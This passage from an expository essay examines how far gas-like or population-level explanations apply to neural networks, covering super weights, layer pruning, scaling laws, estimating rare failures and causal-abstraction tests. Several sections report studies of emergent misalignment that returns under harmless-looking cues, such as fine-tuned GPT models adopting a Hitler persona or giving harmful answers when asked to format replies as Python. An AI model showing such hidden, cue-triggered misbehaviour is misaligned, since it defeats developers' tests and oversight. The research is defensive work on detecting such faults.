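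Later research confirmed the effect but left open how common it is. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the super weights that Yu and colleagues identified in five models. Perplexity rose enormously in all five, for example from 9.6 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. Removing two of the largest weights from each of five other models had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but a super weight need not be among a model's largest. Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in the activations, so the five unaffected models may contain super weights that a search by size missed.

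The design of the network may matter too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) describes a small test on several such models. Only one, Qwen3-MoE, stopped producing coherent text when Wesel removed the candidate weights. Wesel suggests that the usual training methods for these models spread influence more evenly, but has not tested this by training models in different ways.

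Most weights do matter very little individually. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found that a small subset of parameters has a disproportionate influence on performance, while the vast majority have hardly any. Someone who deleted random weights from Llama-7B could easily conclude that the model was like a gas, because each try has only about a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting the super weight.

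Super weights show that a network's weights aren't interchangeable, but they don't refute explanations based on the prompt. A super weight has the same value and produces much the same activation whatever the prompt, so it can't explain why Gemma's answer changes when the parameters are called a and b instead of max and min.

### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, provide some of the best evidence for the essay's claim about layers. They removed blocks of layers and briefly retrained the models to repair the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-2-70B lost little accuracy until about half its layers were gone. For Qwen models, the threshold was about 20%. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped adjacent ones without retraining,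 and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting text.

This robustness might look like the averaging of molecular impacts. In these models each layer adds its result to a running total:

final state = initial state + contribution of layer 1 + contribution of layer 2 + … + contribution of the last layer.

Losing a few contributions would change little if they were numerous and independent, but Gromov and colleagues point out that each layer's contribution depends on the total left by the layers before it. They propose that some layers are dispensable because they change the total only slightly. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model build little on the results of earlier ones, which would also make layers easier to remove.

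Layers are not generally interchangeable, though. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes skipping or repeating blocks of layers in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy collapsed when a block crossed a boundary at layer 6. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy slightly, and skipping layers after layer 25 made little difference.

The effect of removing layers also depends on the task. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. After two or three layers were removed, letting the model reason for longer stopped helping. Some damaged models repeated the same step over and over.

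Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar difference. Removing layers reduced a Llama model's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining all its remaining weights on problems of the same kind raised accuracy only to 51.5%. When they removed one layer at a time, the Llama model often failed without certain middle layers at sums like (7 + 5) − 6, even when it only had to produce the first token of the answer. Removing single layers affected article summarising much less.

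A small rise in the error rate per step can do much more damage when the reasoning is long. Suppose removing a layer reduces the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The success rate on a ten-step problem falls from 99% to 90%, but on a 500-step problem it falls from 61% to less than 1%. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better, but the errors do not cancel out as the fluctuations of molecules do.

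Layer removal is also a problematic defence of higher-level explanations, because conditional irrelevance applies to details that do affect the outcome, as a gas's molecules do. Removing half of the molecules at the same volume and temperature halves the pressure, but rearranging them without changing their number, the volume or the temperature leaves the pressure the same. If researchers can delete a layer without affecting a behaviour, the layer may be unnecessary for that behaviour. The deletion doesn't identify a coarse variable that captures the influence of the layers that do matter.

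### Equilibrium, scale and exceptions in trained networks

Training does not clearly lead to anything like the equilibrium of a gas. It usually estimates each correction from a small random batch of examples, which makes the corrections noisy. Physicists sometimes compare the strength of this noise to a temperature, but Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that the noise generally differs between directions and depends on the current weights and the data. The equations of equilibrium therefore need not apply. The equilibrium of a gas also does not depend on its starting arrangement, whereas Yang and Park's networks generalised very differently when they started from different random weights.

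Neural networks also lack a dependable separation of scales. The effect of the super weight, a single number, spreads to every later layer, and renaming two parameters can change Gemma's answer. In this respect, weather is a closer comparison than a gas. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because each small parcel of air is close to equilibrium, but they still need the temperature, pressure and wind at a huge number of places, and a small error in those measurements can ruin a forecast for the next two weeks.

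Exceptions also matter more for a network than for a gas. Users choose their prompts, and some look for ones that make a model misbehave, whereas nobody can arrange the molecules of a gas into one of its exceptional states.

### Networks of unlimited width

The comparison with a gas is close to exact for very wide networks, meaning those with many units in each layer. Theorists study what happens as this width grows without limit. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, so each unit adds up very many independent contributions, and differences between individual weights average out. The network's behaviour then depends on a few statistics, such as how widely the weights vary.

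What happens during training depends on how the designer scales the sum. Take a network with one layer of n units between its input and its output. Each unit computes a feature h of the input, and

output = s × (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ),

where the a's are weights of ordinary size and s is a scaling factor. Suppose training has to change the output by 1 by adjusting the features.

If s is 1/√n, a change of about 1/√n in each feature is enough, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With a million units, each feature changes by about 0.001, and in the limit, called the *neural tangent kernel* limit, it doesn't change at all. The network then computes its output for a new input by comparing that input with the training examples, using a similarity measure (the kernel) that was fixed before training began. Someone who knew the kernel, the training data, the training procedure and the network's initial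 function could work out its outputs without knowing any individual weight.

Language models are useful because they learn features, which a network in this limit can't do. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) calls this inability a fatal weakness of the limit as a model of real networks. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) notes that pretraining would be futile, since fine-tuning a pretrained network would give the same result as fine-tuning a random one. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, seems to depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

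If s is 1/n instead, each feature has to change by about 1, however wide the network is. This is the *mean-field* limit, in which theorists describe the network by the share of units with each combination of weights, much as a physicist describes a gas by the share of molecules at each speed. Individual units still don't matter, but the features change during training. A related method, maximal-update scaling, adjusts the starting weights and the size of the corrections layer by layer so that deeper networks also learn features. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compares four scalings and finds that only maximal-update scaling lets the features change while keeping them varied.

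In a mean-field network, it makes no difference which unit carries a particular feature, so that detail is conditionally irrelevant. But the features the network has learned do matter, and describing them all may take far more than a few numbers. So even if a network's units are interchangeable, like the molecules of a gas, researchers may still need to find out what those units represent.

Real networks have a finite width, so both limits are approximations. In either limit, deleting a single weight would have a vanishingly small effect. Llama-7B's super weight shows that at least some large language models are far from both limits in this respect.

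### Laws for averages and explanations of single answers

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of deep learning modelled on physics is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". It would start from the equations of training and predict coarse statistics of a network's training, internal representations and performance. They compare networks of unlimited width to an idealised gas with unlimited molecules and volume. They also compare the simple regularities found in experiments on networks to early physical laws such as Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume.

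Scaling laws are a good example. A model's loss is its average error in predicting text, and over wide ranges it falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, the data or the computation used in training. A common form is

loss = minimum + A/Cᵅ,

where C is the amount of computation and the other quantities come from fitting the curve to smaller models. If α were 0.1, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the loss above the minimum. Like the gas law, this relation makes no mention of individual parts. Huang and Deng say that researchers are still investigating why it holds.

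Part of the smoothness comes from averaging over text rather than over the parts of a network. If the error on a single token has a standard deviation of 2, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard deviation of 0.002. Real tokens from the same document are correlated, so the true figure is larger, but it can still be small if the test includes enough documents.

Gromov and colleagues' experiment shows how much it matters what we choose to explain. As they removed layers from Llama-2-70B and retrained it, the average loss rose slowly and smoothly until at least 80% of the layers were gone. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then fell sharply when they removed between 40% and 50% of the layers, a drop that the average loss did not reveal.

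The average loss on a large body of text is thus gas-like, as is its trend as models grow. A few coarse quantities can largely explain both, provided that the new models and texts resemble those used to fit the scaling law. Success at long chains of reasoning is much less gas-like, because one error can spoil everything that follows. A particular answer isn't gas-like at all, since there is nothing to average over and a small difference can decide which of two tokens the model outputs. A scaling law could accurately predict the loss of Gemma's successor without indicating whether that model would state the range of randomNum correctly.

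A particular answer may still have a simple higher-level cause, as the example of Gemma and the parameter names showed. The evidence for that explanation came from editing the prompt, and the comparison with a gas adds nothing to it. Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to explain everything about a network either. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two approaches to help each other.

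## Checking the comparison with a population

Ecologists and epidemiologists also explain averages, but the members of their populations differ from one another far more than gas molecules do. These scientists often succeed without describing what happens inside any one member, so a population may be a better comparison than a gas for a neural network's behaviour.

### Foxes and rabbits

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel asked why a fox ate a particular rabbit. One answer is that there were a lot of foxes. Another is that the rabbit passed through the capture space of one fox, roughly the area in which that fox could catch it. The large number of foxes helps explain why the rabbit died rather than survived, but not why this fox caught it that afternoon rather than another fox catching it the next day.

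Suppose 100 foxes live in an area, and each rabbit has a 1% chance per day of being caught by one of them. Over 100 days, a rabbit's chance of dying this way is 63.4%. If the risk is proportional to the number of foxes, removing the fox that caught our rabbit would have lowered that chance only to 63.0%, because 99 other foxes would still have been hunting. Halving the number of foxes would have lowered it to 39.4%.

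Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, gives the example of a county that has many foxes because the rabbits had a good spring. Ecologists can leave each rabbit's movements and matings out of the explanation, although these greatly affect the foxes.

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* denies that leaving out detail is a virtue in itself. The paper divides an explanation into a basis (what happened) and a link (a conditional that connects it to the outcome). If Bob coughs at a concert and annoys the conductor, the most informative basis is that Bob coughed, and the most informative link is that anyone's cough would annoy the conductor. Adding detail makes the basis more informative but the link less so. By this standard, a good explanation of the rabbit's death would name the fox and add that nearly any other fox would have done the same.

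This is good advice when both explanations make the event equally probable, which the paper assumes. In the example with 100 foxes, however, the size of the population made the rabbit's death fairly likely, while the encounter with the fox made it almost certain. The two explanations answer different questions and don't compete. Robertson and Wilson (2024) make the same point about a bushfire in the introduction to *Levels of Explanation*. Lightning competes with a discarded match as an explanation of the fire, but not with climate change.

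### Smoking and lung cancer

Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer before anyone could describe in detail how smoke turns a healthy cell into a tumour. By the 1950s they had found that smokers developed the disease many times as often as non-smokers, that the risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked, and that it was lower among people who had quit. They couldn't randomly assign people to smoke, so they had to rule out other explanations, such as the statistician Ronald Fisher's suggestion that genes might predispose people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

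The explanations about foxes and cigarettes are good for similar reasons. Each cites a cause that acts on individuals. More foxes put each rabbit at greater risk, and smoke reaches each smoker's lungs. Individuals also differ in many ways that are largely unrelated to one another, so these chance differences tend to balance out in the total. Both explanations address either a rate or why something happened to an individual rather than not happening.

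Belonging to a group explains very little by itself. The philosopher Haslanger contrasts a structured whole, whose parts depend on one another, with an aggregate, such as a handful of treats thrown towards a gully. That a treat was one of the handful does little to explain where it landed. Likewise, "this model errs on 2.7% of prompts" does little to explain any one error. It is more like "foxes eat many rabbits here" than "there are many foxes here", because it counts outcomes without citing a cause. The share of prompts with misleading parameter names is a cause that can explain the error rate.

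Even a good explanation of a rate gives only a probability for a single case. Suppose smokers get lung cancer 15 times as often as non-smokers who are otherwise alike. Then about 14 of every 15 cases among smokers would not have occurred without the smoking. A doctor can tell a smoker with lung cancer that smoking very probably caused the tumour, but can't tell which one in 15 would have developed it anyway.

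In the invented example where a model errs on 85% of functions with misleading names and 1% of the rest, the same arithmetic attributes 84 of every 85 errors on the misleading functions to their names. But researchers don't have to rely on that figure to explain a single error, because they can give the model the same script again with different names. The doctor has no such test, since a patient can't live the same life again without cigarettes.

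### What the population is

Rabbits and patients are easy to count, but for a model there are at least four populations that someone might mean.

| Population | What varies | What a failure rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one prompt | The random draws | This model on this prompt |
| Different prompts | The input | This model on this mix of prompts |
| Copies in use | Users, tools and earlier conversation | This product under these conditions |
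| Training runs | Starting weights and order of the data | This way of training a model |

A failure rate for one population can mislead about another. Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of responses to a set of 1,000 prompts. The first fails once in every 1,000 responses to each prompt. The second always fails on one prompt and never on the rest. A test that takes one response per prompt will find about one failure in either model. But a user who has found the second model's bad prompt can produce the failure at will, which no prompt in the set allows with the first model.

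*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to that prompt shows the behaviour. The paper found that many prompts that seem safe, including attempts to extract dangerous information that the model nearly always refuses, have a small probability above zero.

The difference between training runs can be just as large. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the training examples an instruction that makes an unwanted behaviour seem acceptable, hoping that the model will not behave that way without the instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 ten times on facts that fit Adolf Hitler, with an instruction about adopting an unexpected character. They later told the models to be funny when roleplaying. Some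 never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of responses. An average over the runs would describe the training method but might not describe any of the models, and a company usually releases only one.

### Groups that respond in opposite ways

An average can stay the same while every group within it changes. In this invented example, a developer instructs a model to answer more briefly:

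| Type of question | Share of questions | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Problems with many steps | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| All questions | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The instruction halves the errors on one type of question and triples them on the other, even though the last row shows no overall difference. If a school used the model for equal numbers of both types, the instruction would raise the error rate from 10% to 17.5%.

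Dubiński and colleagues found a real case in which the average trend did not hold for every question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked it unrelated questions in a format that resembled the code. As the share of insecure code in the training data rose from 20% to 90%, the average rate of misaligned answers rose from 22.3% to 25.0%. But on some questions, including one in which a user offers to grant the model a wish, the rate fell over part of that range as the share of insecure code increased. They trained six models at each of three mixtures and concluded that chance did not explain the pattern.

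### Copies of one model

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same weights, whereas one fox can be slow or unlucky without affecting the others.

Suppose 1,000 offices each ask someone to check the same contract, and each checker has a 1% chance of missing a flaw. If the checkers err independently, about 10 of them will miss it, give or take 3. Now suppose every office uses the same model with the same prompt, and the model always outputs its most probable token. Either every copy misses the flaw or none does. If there is a 1% chance that this model misses it, the expected number of errors is still 10, but there is now a 1% chance of 1,000 errors. Real copies fall between these extremes because their prompts and random draws differ. Even so, a second copy is a less reliable check on the first than an independent reviewer with the same error rate.

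Shared faults also reduce the amount of information in a test. If a test collects m responses to each prompt, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise average is

total responses / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If a model gives 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 responses provide about as much information as 198 independent ones. Correlation between the parts of a network causes the same problem, but it affects the model's calculations rather than the evidence about the model.

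### Inputs that people choose

A test measures the failure rate on its own mix of prompts, which may differ from the mix the model receives in use. A model that fails on 1% of medical questions and 0.01% of everything else will fail much more often at a clinic than in a general test.

People who want a model to fail can deliberately change the mix of prompts it receives. If one prompt in a million produces a harmful answer, a random sample of ordinary use will seldom include it. Once someone finds that prompt and posts it online, thousands of people may send it within a day. The average is then a poor guide, and the most effective prompt anyone can find matters more. Epidemiologists also face changing populations, but smokers don't search for the cigarettes most likely to give them cancer.

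### When a test finds no failures

If a model shows a behaviour with probability p in each response, the chance that the behaviour never occurs in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the limit of about 3/n for a behaviour that never occurs in n responses.

For 10,000 trials without a failure, that limit is 3 in 10,000. A model used a million times a day could therefore fail about 300 times a day and still have a 5% chance of passing the test. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. A developer who wanted at most a 5% chance of any failure in a year would need more than 20 billion.

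These figures assume independent trials that resemble real use. If the 10,000 trials were 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, and each prompt either always or never caused the failure, they would amount to only 100 independent trials. The limit would then be about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

More sampling is not always a practical solution. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, point out that when a probability is far below 1/n, n random trials almost always give a result of zero. Such a test can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰ from one of 1 in 10²⁰.

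### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a sample

Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by using its elicitation probability instead of only recording whether it failed. They then look at how the highest probabilities in the sample increase as the sample grows.

For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the number of prompts rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, the threshold will be 10⁻², or 1%, for the top 1 in 10,000 and 10% for the top 1 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a sample and extend it. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples.

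The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for up to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within that range. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

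The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all requests, which can be high even if no single request is likely to cause one. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, at least one failure will occur about 63% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed answer, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other answers with the same meaning. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt. If a failure depends on a cue that appears in none of the sampled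 prompts, the pattern that the method extends may show no sign of it.

### Estimating rare outputs from activations

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the very small probability that a chosen token would be a language model's most probable output, using far fewer runs of the model than random sampling needs. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of inputs, such as random strings of Spanish tokens. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

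One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The other approach uses the model's activations. A method called quadratic logit decomposition records the activations just before the output for many ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real activations yield about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the chosen token.

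Importance sampling gave the best results. Quadratic logit decomposition did worse but beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still want to develop methods that use activations, because a search for inputs that produce a given output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. For example, the SHA-256 function scrambles any input into a string of fixed length. Finding an input that gives a chosen string is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of how often that string will occur.

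*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no suitable input and so estimated a probability of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate the probability because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu's method reaches the rare output in stages, at each stage keeping the activations that come closest to producing the output and varying them. For example, it can split a probability of 1 in 100 million into eight successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10.

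Their method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equally well on the two-layer model, when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. Quadratic logit decomposition could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

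All of this concerns tiny models and single tokens. The failures that worry developers usually involve long responses or a series of actions, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of real prompts. Even when the estimates come from activations, they are rates for a population of inputs and don't identify which components cause the output.

### Faults that appear only in certain contexts

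Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, such as training on insecure code. It seems to disappear when developers take certain precautions. To test whether it had really gone, Dubiński and colleagues asked fine-tuned models a standard set of questions, then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training data.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
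|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with 10% ordinary answers | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary answers | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users request for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cues were often harmless in themselves. For the models in the first and third rows, the researchers added an instruction to format answers as a piece of Python text. For the fish recipes, they changed "How do I make a quick buck?" to ask about the maritime industry. With these cues, models gave harmful answers about subjects unrelated to code or cooking.

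The last row qualifies the earlier finding that a legitimate request for insecure code mostly removes the effect. In GPT-4.1, the misbehaviour returned when a question included a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this pattern, with a rate of 0.3%.

A large random test can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 25% of prompts that contain the cue and to no others, and the cue appears in 1 of every 10,000 test prompts. The overall rate is 0.0025%, so a test of 10,000 independent prompts has a 78% chance of finding no misaligned answers. If a company builds the model into a product where every prompt contains the cue, such as a request to answer as Python text, the rate will be 25%.

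A population-level explanation can handle this case if it divides the prompts by whether they contain the cue, but this requires knowing which cue to look for. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that people without access to the training data would guess the cue or could search every possibility. In the experiment with facts about Hitler, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back, although the instruction used in training meant the opposite.

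The experiments used small amounts of fine-tuning on data chosen to cause trouble. They did not cover reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs and which developers use for their most capable models. The precautions also lowered the rate of misaligned answers, even when a cue was present.

A model can develop a context-dependent fault even when its training data contains no bad behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on well-behaved examples made them behave worse on a related type of question. The damage mostly stayed within that type, whereas a cue in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments led to misbehaviour on many subjects. Privacy questions were an exception, with safety training raising the rate of misaligned answers to 13% in one small Llama model. Scores on broad alignment tests did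 not get much worse, so a developer relying on them could miss the problem.

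## Checking a higher-level account against the network's internals

A developer who can't guess which cue brings out a fault may decide to look inside the network instead. An explanation of what happens there still has to leave out detail, because a language model can compute millions of activations for even a short prompt. Researchers replace these with a few variables, such as "which of the two people is giving the present". Mechanistic explanations therefore have to pass Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance too. Once those variables are fixed, the remaining differences between activations should not affect the behaviour.

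### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Two cash registers might both add 27 and 15, one by adding the columns and carrying the 1, the other by adding 1 to 27 fifteen times. They match at the computational level but use different algorithms, and either algorithm could run on gears or on transistors.

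Experiments on prompts mainly show which outputs a network gives for which inputs, and many algorithms could produce the same outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, between the raw weights and the observable behaviour.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) write that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour but don't specify what the component does. They cite research on a GPT model in which editing the layers that carried a fact was not necessarily an effective way to change it. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood the role of each part better only after they had proposed the steps that speech processing requires.

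### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. It is a formal relation under which a simple causal model correctly summarises the effects of interventions inside the network. Stanford AI Lab introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c, and always gets the right answer. One hypothesis is that it first adds a and b to get an intermediate sum, S, and then adds c. The test has five steps:

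1. *Write the simple causal model.* Here, S = a + b and output = S + c.
2. *Map its variables to the network.* The researcher proposes that a particular group of activations, L, holds the value of S.
3. *Work out what a swap should do.* The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives S = 3 and an output of 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), which gives S = 9. Putting the source's S into the base calculation gives 9 + 3, so the predicted output is 12.
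4. *Make the swap in the network.* The researcher runs the network on the source input and records the activations in L. They then run it on the base input, overwrite L with the recorded values, and let the rest of the calculation continue.
5. *Compare the outputs.* If the network returns 12, this is evidence that L holds S.

This kind of swap is an *interchange intervention*. It has an advantage over setting activations to zero because the network produces the copied values for some input. But the combination of source values in L and base values elsewhere may never arise in normal use.

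A wrong output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect, and one of 15 would suggest that L carries everything the answer depends on. An output of 12 would not show which two inputs L carries, because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so copying any two of the three inputs would give 12. Stanford AI Lab's numbers avoid this problem. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying a + b gives 14, copying a + c gives 13, and copying b + c gives 12.

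Swaps can also test conditional irrelevance directly. The sources (4, 5, 6) and (8, 1, 6) both have S = 9, so copying L from either into the base (1, 2, 3) should give 12. If one gives 12 and the other gives 13, then L carries information that affects the output but is missing from S.

A single swap proves little, so researchers make many and calculate the

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction ÷ all swaps tested.

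If 940 of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 94%. This average doesn't show whether the 60 failures are scattered at random or include every case in which c is negative. The score also needs a baseline, since guessing would match about half the time if the output is yes or no and both are equally common.

### A network that picks the larger number

A network can give the right answer every time and still fail the swaps. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. It has three internal units:

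- u₁ = x − y, or 0 if that is negative
- u₂ = y − x, or 0 if that is negative
- u₃ = x + y

The output is half the sum of the three units. For the input (7, 4), the units are 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7.

Geiger and colleagues use this network to illustrate three ways of simplifying a causal model. A researcher can ignore a variable, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of one variable, as when we replace "scarlet" and "crimson" with "red" in the pigeon example. They ignore u₃ and merge u₁ and u₂ into one variable. They then merge that variable's values into two, according to whether x is at least as large as y. The simplified model is the one most people would have guessed, in which the network checks which number is larger and returns it.

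That account gives the right output for every input, but its last simplification makes it an incorrect abstraction of the network, although Geiger and colleagues present it as a correct one. With (7, 4) as the base and (4, 7) as the source, x is smaller than y in the source, so the account predicts that after the swap the network will return the base's y, which is 4. Copying u₁ and u₂ from the source actually gives (0 + 3 + 11) ÷ 2, which is 7.

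The rest of the calculation depends on the size of the gap between the two numbers, not its direction, but the account keeps only the direction. A better account is that the network adds the sum of the numbers to the gap between them and halves the result. With a gap of 5 from the source (9, 4) and a sum of 11 from the base (7, 4), this account predicts (5 + 11) ÷ 2 = 8, which is what the network returns. One variable can safely replace both u₁ and u₂ because it makes no difference which of them carries the gap.

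### Neurons, directions and regions

Before making a swap, a researcher has to decide how much of the network to copy. Copying too much makes the test trivial. If someone copies an entire layer of the adding network from the source, the output will be 15 whatever algorithm the network uses, because everything later depends on that layer. But the swap may transfer only part of a variable if the researcher copies too little.

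Single neurons are often the wrong units to swap because a trained network tends to spread each variable across many of them. Suppose a network represents two quantities, p and q, by storing p + q in one neuron and p − q in another. For the base, p = 3 and q = 1, so the neurons hold 4 and 2. For the source, p = 5 and q = 2, so they hold 7 and 3. Copying only the first neuron from the source into the base gives 7 and 2, which corresponds to p = 4.5 and q = 2.5, so both quantities change but neither takes its source value.

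The researcher can avoid this by converting the two neurons' values into p (half their sum) and q (half their difference). They then replace p alone and convert back, which gives 6 and 4. A weighted combination of neurons like p is a *direction* in the space of activations. Apart from a change of scale, the conversion is a rotation of the axes, and the same method works for hundreds of neurons at once.

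Rotation was necessary for a network trained on a test that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The test shows two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm is to check each pair separately and compare the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to find this algorithm in a trained network. The researchers found no sets of neurons that played the roles of the two intermediate results, but rotating a layer's activations revealed them. They used distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible.

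Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers often choose between neurons, directions and larger components by following previous studies, not for a reason connected with the behaviour. They recommend letting the proposed algorithm guide the choice. For example, speech researchers had long supposed that the brain must divide sound into segments. They made progress on how it does so by studying the rhythmic activity of large groups of neurons rather than the wiring of individual circuits. Vilas and colleagues note that some explanations of how language models recall facts similarly describe what whole sub-modules do without mentioning their neurons.

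### Reading a direction and steering with it

Representation engineering works mainly with directions. It has two parts, reading and steering. To read a property such as honesty, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest statements and look for a direction that separates the two groups. One method is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Another is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. To steer the model, they change its activations as it runs:

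new activation = old activation + α × direction,

where α sets the strength of the push. They then check whether the model's answers become more honest, for instance, as α increases.

A probe can accurately predict a network's behaviour from an activation that has no effect on that behaviour. For example, two activations might both rise whenever a request is harmful, while only the second affects whether the model refuses. A probe trained on the first would predict refusals just as well as one trained on the second, but changing the first would not affect whether the model refuses. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

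Millière and Buckner say that a pattern of activations must meet three conditions to represent a property. It must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. In the test with two pairs, a researcher could set the variable for the second pair to "matching" when the objects differ. If the network then answers as though they matched, that supports the second and third conditions. An ordinary probe provides evidence only for the first, as do the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested on Gemma.

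Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They also cite steering directions that worked less well on prompts unlike those used to find them, and model edits that stopped working when the question was paraphrased.

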